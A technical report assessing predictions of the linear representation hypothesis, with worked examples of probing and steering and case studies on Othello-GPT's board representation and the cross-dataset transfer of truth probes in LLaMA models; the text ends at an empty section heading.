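# Predictions of the linear representation hypothesis, and how they fared

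## What the hypothesis claims and what counts as a prediction

The linear representation hypothesis is a conjecture that artificial neural networks, including the language models behind chatbots, represent each concept as a direction in a space of numbers, and represent several concepts at once by adding their directions together. The idea goes back to studies of word meaning in the early 2010s and took its present form in 2022. Many of the methods researchers use to read what a model is processing, or to change what it does, now depend on the hypothesis.

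*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 11 new papers that used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2023 and 447 in 2025. A substantial fraction of the work it surveyed assumes the hypothesis to justify a method. The hypothesis nevertheless has a reputation for success, and some of that reputation may rest on results that people explained only after seeing them. To separate those from results predicted in advance, we need an exact statement of the hypothesis and a rule for what counts as a prediction.

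### Activations, features and directions

A language model converts text into numbers and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new list of numbers from the one it receives, and the model turns the last layer's list into a probability for every word that might come next. An activation is the list that one layer computes for one input. In large models it has thousands of numbers. An activation is a vector, which can be pictured as an arrow or a point in a space with one dimension for each number.

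A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is French" or "this review is favourable". A direction is a vector of length one. If the hypothesis is right, a feature varies along a direction, so the further an activation extends along the French direction, the more French the text.

*Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (Mikolov, Yih and Zweig, 2013) contains the best-known illustration. In the word vectors that a network had learned, king − man + woman is very close to queen. The vector from man to woman is roughly the same as the vector from king to queen, as though the space had a direction for gender.

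### The 2022 definition and its two halves

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, a paper largely from the AI company Anthropic, turned this intuition into a general definition. Suppose an input has features f₁, f₂ and so on, present with strengths x₁, x₂ and so on, and suppose each feature fᵢ has a direction Wᵢ of its own. The representation is linear if the activation is the sum

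x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

Under the hypothesis, only the step from features to activation has to be linear. Whether a text is sarcastic may be a very complicated function of its words, but the hypothesis concerns how the network represents the result once it has been computed. A network can also represent more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are nearly but not exactly perpendicular, an arrangement known as superposition.

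Elhage and colleagues expected this format because each layer of a network consists mostly of weighted sums, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature in a single step only if the feature lies along a direction. They granted that one can construct non-linear representations and recover the information over several layers, but their intuition was that this would generally be inefficient for networks. They hypothesised that linearity is "widespread", not that it is universal, so a single non-linear feature would not refute them.

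*Toy Models of Superposition* does not settle on a definition of a feature. It considers three: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, or any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. It was written with the third in mind, but calls that definition slightly circular and warns against committing to one too early. It also points out that whether a representation is linear depends on what one takes the features to be. Someone who finds a feature that does not lie along a line can therefore always propose that the real features are different ones.

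There is a second difficulty, which Chris Olah, one of the paper's authors, raised in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). The definition "conflates two importantly different claims". One is that each feature is one-dimensional, a single line with more of the feature at one end and less at the other. The other is that features behave linearly in the mathematician's sense: they combine by addition, and a stronger feature is a longer arrow pointing the same way. (Olah has since reserved the word "linear" for the second claim.)

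Either claim could be true without the other. A network might place the days of the week around a circle, which takes two dimensions, and still add a day's point on that circle to whatever else it represents and scale it up or down. Or it might represent "French" and "favourable" along one line each when they occur alone, but give a favourable French review an activation far from the sum of the two.

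Adding the vectors for two objects does not record how the objects are related. In *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) point out that if a network only adds a duck vector to a capybara vector, a duck sitting on a capybara and a capybara sitting on a duck get the same representation. A network that can tell the scenes apart must do more than add those two vectors, though whatever else it does may also involve addition.

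### Reading, strengthening and removing a feature

The operations that researchers perform on real models are simple enough to do by hand in two dimensions. Imagine a network whose activations hold only two numbers. Let the direction for favourable sentiment be (0.6, 0.8) and the direction for French be (0.8, −0.6). Both arrows have length one and they are perpendicular. A French review with sentiment at strength 2 and Frenchness at strength 1 then has the activation

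2 × (0.6, 0.8) + 1 × (0.8, −0.6) = (2, 1).

The dot product of the activation with the sentiment direction gives the strength of the sentiment. We multiply their matching entries and add the results, which gives 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, the strength we put in. A linear probe also computes a weighted sum of the activation's entries, but the researcher doesn't know the weights beforehand and fits them to labelled examples.

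Researchers can strengthen the sentiment by adding a multiple of its direction to the activation while the model runs. The added vector is called a steering vector. Adding 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.4) moves the activation to (3.8, 3.4), which raises the sentiment reading from 2 to 5 and leaves the French reading at 1.

Subtracting the part of the activation that lies along the sentiment direction, here 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), removes the sentiment. This operation is a projection, and researchers call it ablation when they apply it to a running model. It leaves (0.8, −0.6), where the sentiment reading is 0 and the French reading is still 1.

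These calculations worked because the two directions were perpendicular. If the French direction is (1, 0) instead and everything else stays the same, the review's activation becomes (2.2, 1.6). Its dot product with the sentiment direction is now 2.6 instead of 2, because the French direction overlaps with the sentiment direction. A probe with the weights (0, 1.25) recovers the correct value of 2. But those weights point in a different direction from the one the network uses to store sentiment, and they make a poor steering vector. Adding them once raises sentiment by about 1.6 but also lowers Frenchness by about 0.9. Subtracting everything that lies along (0.6, 0.8) no longer makes the review neutral either, since it leaves a slightly negative sentiment of −0.6.

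Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) draw the same lesson in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* from a similar example with the features "cat" and "happy". Reading a feature accurately requires only that its probe be perpendicular to the stored directions of the other features; the stored directions need not be perpendicular to one another.

### Why one success does not guarantee the next

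*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) distinguishes several senses of "linear". A concept might correspond to a direction shared by word pairs (king and queen, man and woman), to a probe that measures it, or to a vector that changes it without changing other concepts. In a talk, *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, Veitch remarked that these "a priori do not obviously have anything to do with each other". Even so, people often cite a working probe, a working steering vector and an interpretable list of components as three confirmations of one hypothesis.

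The three authors then proved that, under certain conditions, the direction that word pairs share works as a probe, and the direction that pairs of contexts share ("He is the monarch of England", "She is the monarch of England") works as a steering vector. The theorems apply where the model compares its final activation with a stored vector for each candidate word. The two directions coincide if one measures angles so that concepts which can vary independently, like gender and language, are perpendicular. The ordinary dot product need not measure angles this way, because training does not single out one geometry. One can stretch the space of activations and compensate in the space of word vectors without changing any of the model's word probabilities.

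This unifies reading and intervening, but Lee and colleagues object that it covers only the last layer, whereas experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure and the most effective interventions in the middle layers. For most published tests, then, reading and intervening remain separate empirical questions.

Reading a concept with a probe could succeed even when intervention fails. If French texts were disproportionately about men, a probe for gender could learn to partly detect French and still score well on similar texts. Park and colleagues use this case to distinguish what a probe learns from the concept itself. A probe might also find information that is present but that no later layer uses. Lee and colleagues therefore distinguish whether a representation has formed, which probes can establish, from whether the model uses it, which only an intervention can establish. Wattenberg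 and Viégas collect several reports in which the best vector for predicting a model's behaviour differed from the best vector for controlling it.

Features could also be linear in the 2022 sense even if a linear probe fails to recover them. Suppose a layer stores m possible features, of which at most k are active at once. If any decoder is allowed, the number of neurons needed grows roughly as k log(m/k). Garg and colleagues proved that if the decoder has to be linear, the number grows almost with the square of k. Linear access is therefore a stronger condition than linear representation, although Elhage and colleagues had listed it as a benefit that comes with linear representation.

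Even the two interventions test different things. Adding a vector shows whether a shift in that direction is enough to change behaviour, while removing a direction shows whether the behaviour depends on it. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) points out that they also depend on different properties of the vector, since its length affects steering but makes no difference when its direction is projected out. Yao, Li and Liu therefore see the hypothesis as a family of claims.

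Decomposition is the most demanding claim because it has to account for the whole activation, whereas a probe or a steering vector concerns one feature. We can't tell a good decomposition from a bad one by arithmetic alone. The activation (2, 1) is 2 parts sentiment and 1 part French, but it is also 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1), or a sum along any other two directions that are not parallel. The claim therefore has content only if each part means something on its own. Sparse autoencoders are small networks that learn a large dictionary of directions and rewrite each activation as a sum of a few of them. Limiting the sum to a few directions narrows the choice, but according to Yao and colleagues, constraints of this kind generally reduce the ambiguity without eliminating it.

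### Prediction and accommodation

When someone writes that the hypothesis "predicts" a result, either a researcher derived the result and then checked for it, or the result came first and a researcher found a way to make the hypothesis fit it. Philosophers call the second accommodation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the dispute over whether the difference matters to the nineteenth century. William Whewell thought that a theory that correctly predicts a surprising fact cannot have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes were well suited to impressing the ignorant.

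Karl Popper counted only risky predictions, those that an observation could contradict. A theory flexible enough to explain any observation makes no such predictions. Imre Lakatos applied a similar standard to theories as they change over time. Scientists regularly adjust a theory's less central assumptions to protect its core from conflicting results. Lakatos accepted this, provided that each new version also predicted some unexpected fact. He considered a run of adjustments that only explained known anomalies a bad sign.

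Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which all features that networks use are linear, from a weak version, in which some are. A single nonlinear feature would refute the strong version, but any number of them would be compatible with the weak version, because it claims only that some features are linear. They find that most of the literature implicitly uses the weak version.

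Predicting a result in advance can provide stronger evidence than accounting for it afterwards. Patrick Maher illustrated this with a thought experiment, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. One person watches 99 coin flips, recites the results and predicts heads for the next flip. Another predicts the same 100 outcomes before any flips and gets the first 99 right. Most of us would put more trust in the second person's prediction for the hundredth flip. The chance of guessing 99 flips correctly is one in 2⁹⁹, so the second person very probably has a method that works, while the first has given no sign of one.

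*Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (Hitchcock and Sober, 2004) explains why a successful prediction can be better evidence for a theory than a good fit to known data. Real data contain noise. A theorist who has all the data may fit a theory to the noise as well as the pattern, and such an overfitted theory does worse on new data. In the paper's example, Penny Predictor builds a theory on part of a data set and forecasts the rest, while Annie Accommodator builds hers on the whole set. Penny's success is evidence that she did not overfit, whereas Annie's good fit does not show this, even if she was just as careful. Knowing who made a prediction adds no evidence if both propose the same theory, or if a critic can score both theories directly for fit and simplicity.

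On the opposing view, only the relation between theory and evidence matters, not which came first. John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He argued that people who propose a hypothesis before the data usually have independent grounds for it, and that those grounds, not the timing, are what make it credible. Some claims made to fit the data are also clearly well supported. Deborah Mayo's example is the average of a class's test scores, which is computed from the scores that support it and could hardly fit them if it were false. Douglas and Magnus, in *State of the field*, report considerable disagreement on the question.

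For the purposes of this report, the two camps are closer than they sound. Colin Howson, who sided with Keynes, noted that setting a theory's adjustable part to match the data produces a more specific claim than the original theory, and so one that was less probable at the outset. On both views, then, after-the-fact adjustment counts against a theory to some degree.

Interpretability research is much more like Annie's situation than Mayo's. A researcher can choose the model, the layer, the wording of the feature, the texts and the method for finding the direction, and readers see the combination that worked without knowing how many others failed. Mayo discusses a study with a similar problem, which compared so many infant training experiences with later personality traits that some strong correlations were bound to turn up by chance. A dated forecast is valuable in such a field because it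 shows that the forecaster did not use the outcome to make these choices. If a later study fixes the choices independently and tests on fresh data, its evidence may be just as good, even if nobody made a forecast.

### Four tests and four verdicts

Four questions follow from this for any result that people credit to the hypothesis.

An expectation counts as a prediction only if researchers recorded it before they had the result. The phrase "we hypothesised that" in a paper's introduction is weak evidence of this, because researchers write introductions after they have the results. A post, a preregistered plan or an earlier paper is better evidence. The word-vector result supports the hypothesis, but the hypothesis did not predict it. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) describes the regularity as found "somewhat surprisingly", and Elhage and colleagues list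 it among the findings that led them to their definition.

Lee and colleagues propose that a claim is testable only if it specifies the model, the place in the model, the feature, the data, and whether it is about the model containing information or using it. The claim that "word vectors solve analogies" was too vague to be right or wrong. In their example, a set of word vectors called GloVe scored 75% on one collection of "a is to b as c is to what" questions and below 30% on a larger one.

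Park and colleagues expected independent concepts to have perpendicular directions, given the right way of measuring angles, and they found such directions in LLaMA-2. But Lee and colleagues cite later work showing that random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular anyway. Random vectors would therefore pass the same test, so passing it is weak evidence about concepts.

The last question is whether the expectation followed from the hypothesis or was merely consistent with it. Someone may expect a steering vector to work because they think features are directions, or because a similar vector recently worked in a similar model. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists several increasingly strong properties that a "linear direction" might have, and notes that partly satisfying them is often enough for steering. A steering experiment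 can therefore succeed even if much of the hypothesis is false.

This report uses three categories. A registered prediction is one that someone stated before the result was known, with evidence of when. An implied expectation is a result that the hypothesis suggests but that nobody is known to have predicted before the test. An accommodation is an explanation or redefinition, made after the result, that makes the hypothesis fit it.

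The outcome of the test is a separate matter, and it gets one of four verdicts.

| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | The result matched the expectation on the terms stated, in a test that could have gone the other way. |
| Partly confirmed | The result matched for some of the models, features or data that the expectation covered, or was clearly weaker than expected. |
| Failed | A fair test gave a result that the expectation ruled out. |
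| Undecided | No adequate test exists, the tests conflict, or the expectation was too vague for any result to settle it. |

An implied expectation can receive any of the four, though a confirmation then counts for less because nobody had committed to the outcome beforehand. An accommodation receives none until it leads to a new, testable expectation. A failed forecast counts against the hypothesis only as far as the forecast followed from it. For example, a steering vector may fail because the feature has no direction, or because the researcher chose the wrong direction.

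## The Othello board: a forecast that hidden structure would be linear

One early test of the hypothesis came from a network that plays Othello. In 2022, its representation of the board seemed to be non-linear. Two researchers who had helped write *Toy Models of Superposition* reportedly disagreed about whether there was an underlying linear representation.

### A network trained only on moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each disc is black on one side and white on the other. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs flip to the player's colour. A disc can flip many times in a game, so reconstructing the board from a list of moves takes some work.

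Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. It has eight layers, and its activations have 512 numbers. It received each game as a list of squares and had to predict the next one. Its training data included neither the rules nor a description of the board. On new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. Memorisation can't explain this, because when they removed every training game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, the error rate was still only 0.02%.

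They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong at every layer, not much better than about 27% on an untrained network. A non-linear probe, a small network with one hidden layer, got only 1.7% wrong at its best layer.

A non-linear probe could score well even if the model doesn't represent the board, because a powerful enough probe could extract the list of moves from the activations and reconstruct the board itself. So Li and colleagues also edited the activations. They chose a square, adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe classified it as holding a different disc, and checked whether the model's predicted moves were legal on the altered board. Over 1,000 cases, the predictions averaged 0.22 errors with the edit and 2.23 without it. In another 1,000 cases, where no legal game could reach the altered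 board, the edit reduced the average from 1.76 errors to 0.18.

These edits suggested that the non-linear representation was real. No list of moves leads to an unreachable board, so the model could hardly have been predicting from the moves alone. Whatever the probe had found clearly affected the model's predictions. Edits based on the linear probes did worse than no edit at all. Li and colleagues concluded that the representation appeared to be "nonlinear in an essential way".

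### The reported forecasts

The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda described the disagreement in a March 2023 blog post, *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*. According to Nanda, Chris Olah had "pre-registered the prediction" that the probe was computing on top of a linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, one of Li's co-authors, thought the representation itself was non-linear.

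This is weak evidence for a forecast. Nanda says the discussion was independent of his work, introduces his account with "I gather", and published it together with the result that favoured Olah. He gives no date for the discussion and no probabilities. But he thanks both men for comments on the work, so each probably had a chance to correct him, and Wattenberg had no obvious reason to leave a false story about his own mistake uncorrected.

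If the account is right, Wattenberg could accept the hypothesis and still expect the Othello board to be an exception, because the hypothesis is only that linear features are widespread.

Nanda also described his own expectations, again after the fact. He had leaned towards "a linear representation of simpler features" from which the probe computed the board. But he considered the successful edits moderate evidence for a non-linear representation, and he wrote that the question "could have gone either way".

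### Mine and theirs

Nanda found the answer while examining individual neurons. One neuron in layer 5 responded to a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 when black was about to move, and to the opposite colors when white was about to move. In both cases, D1 belonged to the opponent and E2 to the player about to move. He wrote in his research notes that linear probes might be failing because the model's representations "don't actually care about white or black". He trained a linear probe to test this idea, and it worked. The model represents whether a disc is "mine" or "theirs" from the point of view of the player about to move.

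Some arithmetic shows why this defeats a linear probe for colour. Write colour as +1 for black and −1 for white. Write the turn as +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. Write ownership as +1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs". Then

colour = ownership × turn

and there are four cases:

| Turn | Ownership | Colour | Ownership × colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
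| −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

Turns alternate, so if each player owns about half the discs, the four cases are equally common. The last column then averages zero, so ownership is uncorrelated with colour. Knowing that a disc is "mine" doesn't help one guess its colour unless one also knows whose turn it is.

Giving a linear probe the turn as well doesn't help. Suppose the probe computes a × ownership + b × turn + d and classifies the disc as black when the total is positive. The first row requires a + b + d to be positive and the last requires −a − b + d to be positive. Their sum is 2d, so d must be positive. The two middle rows require −a + b + d and a − b + d to be negative. Their sum is also 2d, so d must be negative too, and no choice of weights gets all four cases right.

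A non-linear probe can easily compute colour from ownership and turn. The expression |ownership + turn| − 1 equals the colour in every row, and a hidden layer needs only two units to compute the absolute value. Nanda speculated that the original non-linear probe had learned something equivalent. If so, the probe was doing the last step of the calculation itself, as Olah had reportedly predicted.

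The linear probes could get most squares right while learning little about colour, because many squares are empty. The board starts with four discs and gains one per move, so on average about 47% of squares are empty over a whole game. Emptiness is easy to read linearly, because a square stays filled once someone has played there. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest at random would be right about 73% of the time. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear colour probes scored about 75% at most layers.

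The formula also implies that a linear probe for colour should succeed if it sees only positions with black to move, since the turn is then always +1 and colour is the same as ownership. Nanda had trained separate probes for black's and white's moves in this way, and they were nearly perfect. The directions in one were close to the negatives of those in the other, as they should be if the turn merely reverses the sign. (He had left out the first and last five moves of each game, which made the task somewhat easier than the original one.)

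Nanda and colleagues then trained a single linear probe on all moves with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty". It reached 99.6% accuracy on games not used in training, and was more accurate than the non-linear probe for colour at every layer. At the earliest point they tested, the linear probe scored 90.9% and the non-linear probe scored 63.4%.

### Changing the board with a single direction

If ownership is a direction that the model uses, moving the activation along that direction should change the model's representation of the board. Nanda first tried this by reversing the "mine" component for one square after layer 4. The model's predicted moves changed to match the new board, but he called this the weakest part of his investigation. He had only looked at a few cases, and some worked only after he adjusted the strength of the edit or moved it to layer 3. Editing two squares at once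 had a weaker and more fragile effect. Moves the edit made legal also tended to get lower probabilities than moves that had been legal all along.

The follow-up paper supplied the missing benchmark. Over 1,000 cases, adding the ownership direction left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 0.12 for the original gradient method and 2.72 with no edit. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc left 0.02 errors. The scoring was generous in one respect. It took as many of the model's top moves as there were legal moves on the altered board, so the model did not have to predict how many moves were legal. Nanda and colleagues also had to edit several layers for the change to take effect.

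In 2022, edits based on linear colour probes had worked less well than making no edit at all. The 2023 edits used an even simpler operation, and the main difference was that they changed ownership rather than colour. The earlier edits based on non-linear probes had shown that the activations they changed mattered to the model, but not the format in which those activations stored the board. Their success was compatible with a linear representation. If the non-linear probe calculated colour from ownership and turn, then adjusting an activation until the probe's output changed could have worked by shifting the activation along the ownership direction.

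The linear board does not account for everything the model does. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues found cases in which the model computed the legal moves correctly at an earlier layer than the one where the probe could recover the whole board. These cases became more common towards the end. A possible reason is that an empty square is more likely to be a legal move later in the game, so cruder rules may be enough. Edits to the board still worked in the second half of the game, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without an edit.

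### Later checks

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained new Othello models and found the same contrast. Their probes reached at best about 76% accuracy for black and white, and 99.5% for mine and yours. Their edits worked less consistently, mainly in the middle layers and early in the game. Edits in the last two layers had no apparent effect, although the probe was at or near its most accurate there. Hazineh and colleagues also found that the board could be read linearly from a single-layer model, but that the model did not seem to use it when choosing moves.

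Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, distrusted probes, partly because probes can pick up spurious correlations. Instead, they trained seven language models on Othello and compared the models' representations with one another. The representations were very similar, which supports the idea that such models learn the layout of the board. This result has little bearing on the disagreement between Olah and Wattenberg, because Yuan and Søgaard did not compare linear and non-linear accounts of how any one model represents the board.

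Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested whether the ownership probe succeeds by reading something simpler than the board, such as which player originally placed each disc. The test measured how well the placements alone, ignoring all flips, predict the board. Placements predicted black versus white with 80% accuracy, compared with 74% for the linear colour probe. They predicted mine versus theirs with 81% accuracy, compared with 99% for the linear ownership probe. The ownership probe must therefore be picking up the effects of flips, the difficult part of tracking the board, but the colour probe's score is no evidence that it does the same.

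Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, showed that the linear probe's 192 directions, three for each of the 64 squares, can be built from a set of vectors for squares, a set for the three possible contents of a square, and a rule for combining them. So the directions are not independent of one another. Their new probe matched the linear probe's 99% accuracy with little more than half as many parameters, and they suggest that the linear directions may be projections of this richer structure. For any given square and content, though, the new probe still takes a weighted sum of the activation, so the board remains linear in the sense that was in dispute. They also found that linear edits to several squares could be added together with almost no errors, whereas Nanda's double edits had been fragile. However,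 they tried a range of edit strengths for every test case, which makes success easier.

The evidence for a linear board comes from models trained on random games. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports that linear probes can also tell legal moves from illegal ones in the same model. It describes an earlier study by Vafa and others of a version trained on championship games. That version would predict a move after one opening but reject it after another that led to the same board, so it was not relying consistently on a representation of the board, linear or otherwise.

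### How much the forecast ruled out

Olah reportedly predicted that there was a linear representation under the probe, without specifying what it represented. Taken literally, this prediction could hardly fail, because each hidden unit in the original non-linear probe starts by taking a weighted sum of the activation, which is linear. The prediction is informative only if it means that the linear features are few, make sense on their own and affect what the model does.

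Ownership meets all three conditions, and it was not an arbitrary choice of label. A single rule, swapping the two colours on every other move, covers all 64 squares with nothing to adjust. Ownership also suits the game, because swapping the colour of every disc turns black's legal moves into white's. Nanda got the idea from a neuron, not from trying labels until one scored well. Nanda and colleagues later found that some attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier moves, attended only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's.

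Relabelling also doesn't guarantee success. If the model had stored colour along a direction, a linear probe for ownership would have failed, by the same arithmetic in reverse. With only two candidate labels, colour and ownership, and a test on unseen games, luck is not a plausible explanation for 99% accuracy.

Two possible results would have counted against the forecast. If a linear probe trained only on black's moves had still got 20% of squares wrong, alternating turns could not have explained the errors. If the probe had worked but edits along its directions had failed while the gradient edits succeeded, the model would have appeared to use something other than those directions. Either result would have refuted Nanda's idea within days. Either would have been weaker evidence against Olah's forecast as reported, because that forecast let people keep proposing other sets of features.

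Wattenberg was also partly right. Nanda and colleagues, now including Wattenberg, wrote that their results "do not contradict" the original ones. This is true for colour, because the model's activations determine the colour of each disc, but not linearly. Whether that makes colour a non-linear feature depends on which definition in *Toy Models of Superposition* one adopts. Colour is a function of the input, and humans understand it. It fails to qualify as a feature only if features are the properties to which a large enough network would devote a neuron. Wattenberg contributed an analogy. Suppose a network that computes gravity has a neuron equal to the square of the distance between two objects. We could call this a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance. Newton's law uses the square, so the second may be more natural for the network. The paper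 concludes that what counts as a natural feature "may be in the eye of the beholder".

Olah's forecast counts as a registered prediction, though Nanda's account is the only source for it. The verdict is "confirmed" for the claim that this network had a linear representation of the board and used it. This supports the general hypothesis less than the case's reputation suggests, even though Anthropic's 2024 restatement still cites the "Li-Nanda exchange" as evidence. The forecast did not specify the features. The network is also small, and its task has an exact, compact description that a language model's task lacks. Nanda's prediction in his note was riskier, because he specified which labels were wrong and why, and he tested it immediately. But he arrived at it by studying the model's neurons, and he would not have known from the hypothesis alone to look for "mine" and "theirs".

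## Whether a truth probe works on new datasets

A truth probe in a large language model is harder to check than an Othello probe, which researchers could compare with the exact state of the board. The truth probe may have learned something that only correlates with truth in its training examples, so the usual test is to try it on different material. If a model represents truth as a single direction, a probe that separates true from false statements about cities should also work on statements about Spanish vocabulary or arithmetic. Such a probe could serve as a lie detector by showing when a model writes something it represents as false.

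### What researchers expected

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (posted 7 December 2022), Burns, Ye and colleagues looked for truth in a model's activations without using labels. They turned each question into two texts, one answering "Yes" and one answering "No". They then trained a probe to give the two texts probabilities that add up to one and are not both near a half. They argued that few features other than truth behave this way.

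Collin Burns explained the reasoning in a companion post the same month, *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme* (2022). Burns argued that true text is likely to be followed by more true text, so tracking truth helps a model predict the next word. Burns also cited Olah's view that features correspond to directions, and inferred that truth might correspond to one too. Burns guessed that models at the time had only one truth-like feature, roughly "what a human would say is true". A future model with superhuman knowledge would have "only a small number" of them, such as what humans would say and what the model itself believes. One to three yes-or-no questions would probably be enough to tell which was which.

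In the comments on the post, Burns put the probability at 75–80% that such a model would represent the truth even of statements humans can't judge, or that researchers could easily modify it to do so. Most of that probability was for the second possibility. Another commenter thought the number of truth-like features could be enormous. Suppose each of d facts has its own axis, and negating a fact reverses its vector. Then there are 2ᵈ ways to choose signs for the axes, and each gives a direction that assigns opposite answers to a fact and its negation.

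Burns's claims are registered predictions based partly on the linear representation hypothesis, but they are about how many truth-like features a model has. The expectation that a probe trained on one dataset will work on another follows naturally from them, but the papers that tested it stated it together with their results, so it counts as an implied expectation.

### From comparing numbers to translating Spanish

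*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) tested whether truth probes transfer to new datasets, using Meta's LLaMA-2 models. The datasets contained simple true and false statements about facts the models had very likely learned. One had 1,980 comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", and another had 354 statements such as "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'".

In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, probes trained only on "larger than" and "smaller than" statements were more than 95% accurate on the Spanish statements. The two sets share almost no content words, so the probes can't have relied on vocabulary. Transfer was worse in the 7-billion-parameter model, where activations for the number statements clustered by surface details, such as whether the word "eighty" appeared.

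A truth probe might instead detect whether a text is probable. True statements about cities tend to be probable, but when the statements are negated, the probable ones tend to be false. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B assigns "France" the highest probability of any country. Marks and Tegmark therefore also trained probes to separate probable from improbable text. These did worse than chance on datasets where the probable statements tended to be false, so the truth probes must have picked up something other than probability.

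They also tested whether the models used the directions. Their preferred probe, which they called a mass-mean probe, takes the average activation for true statements and subtracts the average for false ones. The more common method, logistic regression, corrects for interference from other features, so its direction can differ from the one in which the model stores truth. To compare the two, Marks and Tegmark added each direction to the activations for false Spanish statements and measured how far the model moved towards labelling them "TRUE". A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model was as confident as it was about genuinely true statements. The results for the 13-billion-parameter model were:

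| Statements used to find the direction | Logistic regression | Mass-mean |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 | 0.77 |
| Cities and their negations | 0.33 | 0.85 |
| "Larger than" | 0.28 | 0.71 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Probable and improbable text | 0.05 | 0.70 |

The mass-mean directions had much larger effects, although both kinds of probe were about equally accurate on the Spanish statements. Adding the "smaller than" statements to the training data made the probes better at detecting truth, but it made the direction much less effective at changing whether the model treated a statement as true. The direction for probable text also worked well in the intervention, even though it predicted truth poorly on other datasets. Truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95 among the Spanish statements, so this intervention can hardly be used to distinguish them. The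 evidence that the probes detect truth is therefore stronger than the evidence that the model uses the same direction.

### How a probe can be exactly backwards

Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann showed in 2023 that earlier truth probes, trained on statements without the word "not", failed on negated ones. Those probes were small neural networks, but Marks and Tegmark report that the linear probes from Burns and colleagues had similar trouble.

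To see how this can happen, suppose an activation has two numbers. The first, truth, is positive if the sentence is true. The second, association, is positive if the sentence pairs a city with its own country, with or without a "not". Association might be the stronger signal in an early layer, so let truth have size 1 and association size 2.

We train a mass-mean probe on the first two sentences below. Half the difference between their activations is (1, 2), so the probe multiplies the first number in a sentence's activation by 1 and the second by 2, adds the results, and classifies the sentence as true if the total is positive.

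| Sentence | True? | Activation | Probe's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | Yes | (1, 2) | 5 |
| Paris is in Japan. | No | (−1, −2) | −5 |
| Paris is not in Japan. | Yes | (1, −2) | −3 |
| Paris is not in France. | No | (−1, 2) | 3 |

The probe gets both affirmative sentences right and both negated ones wrong, even though the activation contains a truth direction. If truth has size g and association has size s, the probe's total for a true negated sentence is g² − s². The probe therefore classifies negated sentences wrongly when association is stronger, can't separate them when the two are equal, and classifies them correctly when truth is stronger. Training on all four sentences solves the problem in every case, because association averages out and the probe uses only the first number.

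Marks and Tegmark found that in early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, the direction from false to true for negated city statements was opposite to the direction for affirmative ones. The two were at right angles in later layers and aligned in still later ones. They suggested that the model first represents something like "close association" and only later truth. Training probes on city statements together with their negations also improved transfer, as this account implies.

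In 2024, Lennart Bürger and others proposed that truth occupies a two-dimensional subspace. One direction separates true from false whether or not the sentence is negated, and the other reverses when the sentence contains "not". In the example, these are the two numbers. The two dimensions can be two ordinary features, so the proposal doesn't need a multidimensional one.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) checked probes at every layer. It measured them by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe gets 1, guessing gets 0.5, and a probe that scores every false statement above every true one gets 0. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on affirmative city statements were nearly perfect on similar statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, the probes from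 layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0. In the middle layers, the probes worked on both.

Poulis and colleagues then measured how much of the truth-related variation lay along each of Bürger's two directions. At layer 7, the direction that reverses under negation accounted for about 0.38 of it and the general direction for about 0.1. At layer 12, the layer Bürger had studied, each accounted for about 0.33. By layer 16, the general direction accounted for more than the other, whose share was falling. They concluded that the two-dimensional picture describes a transition across the model's layers, not a fixed property of truth.

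### Random words that pass for truth

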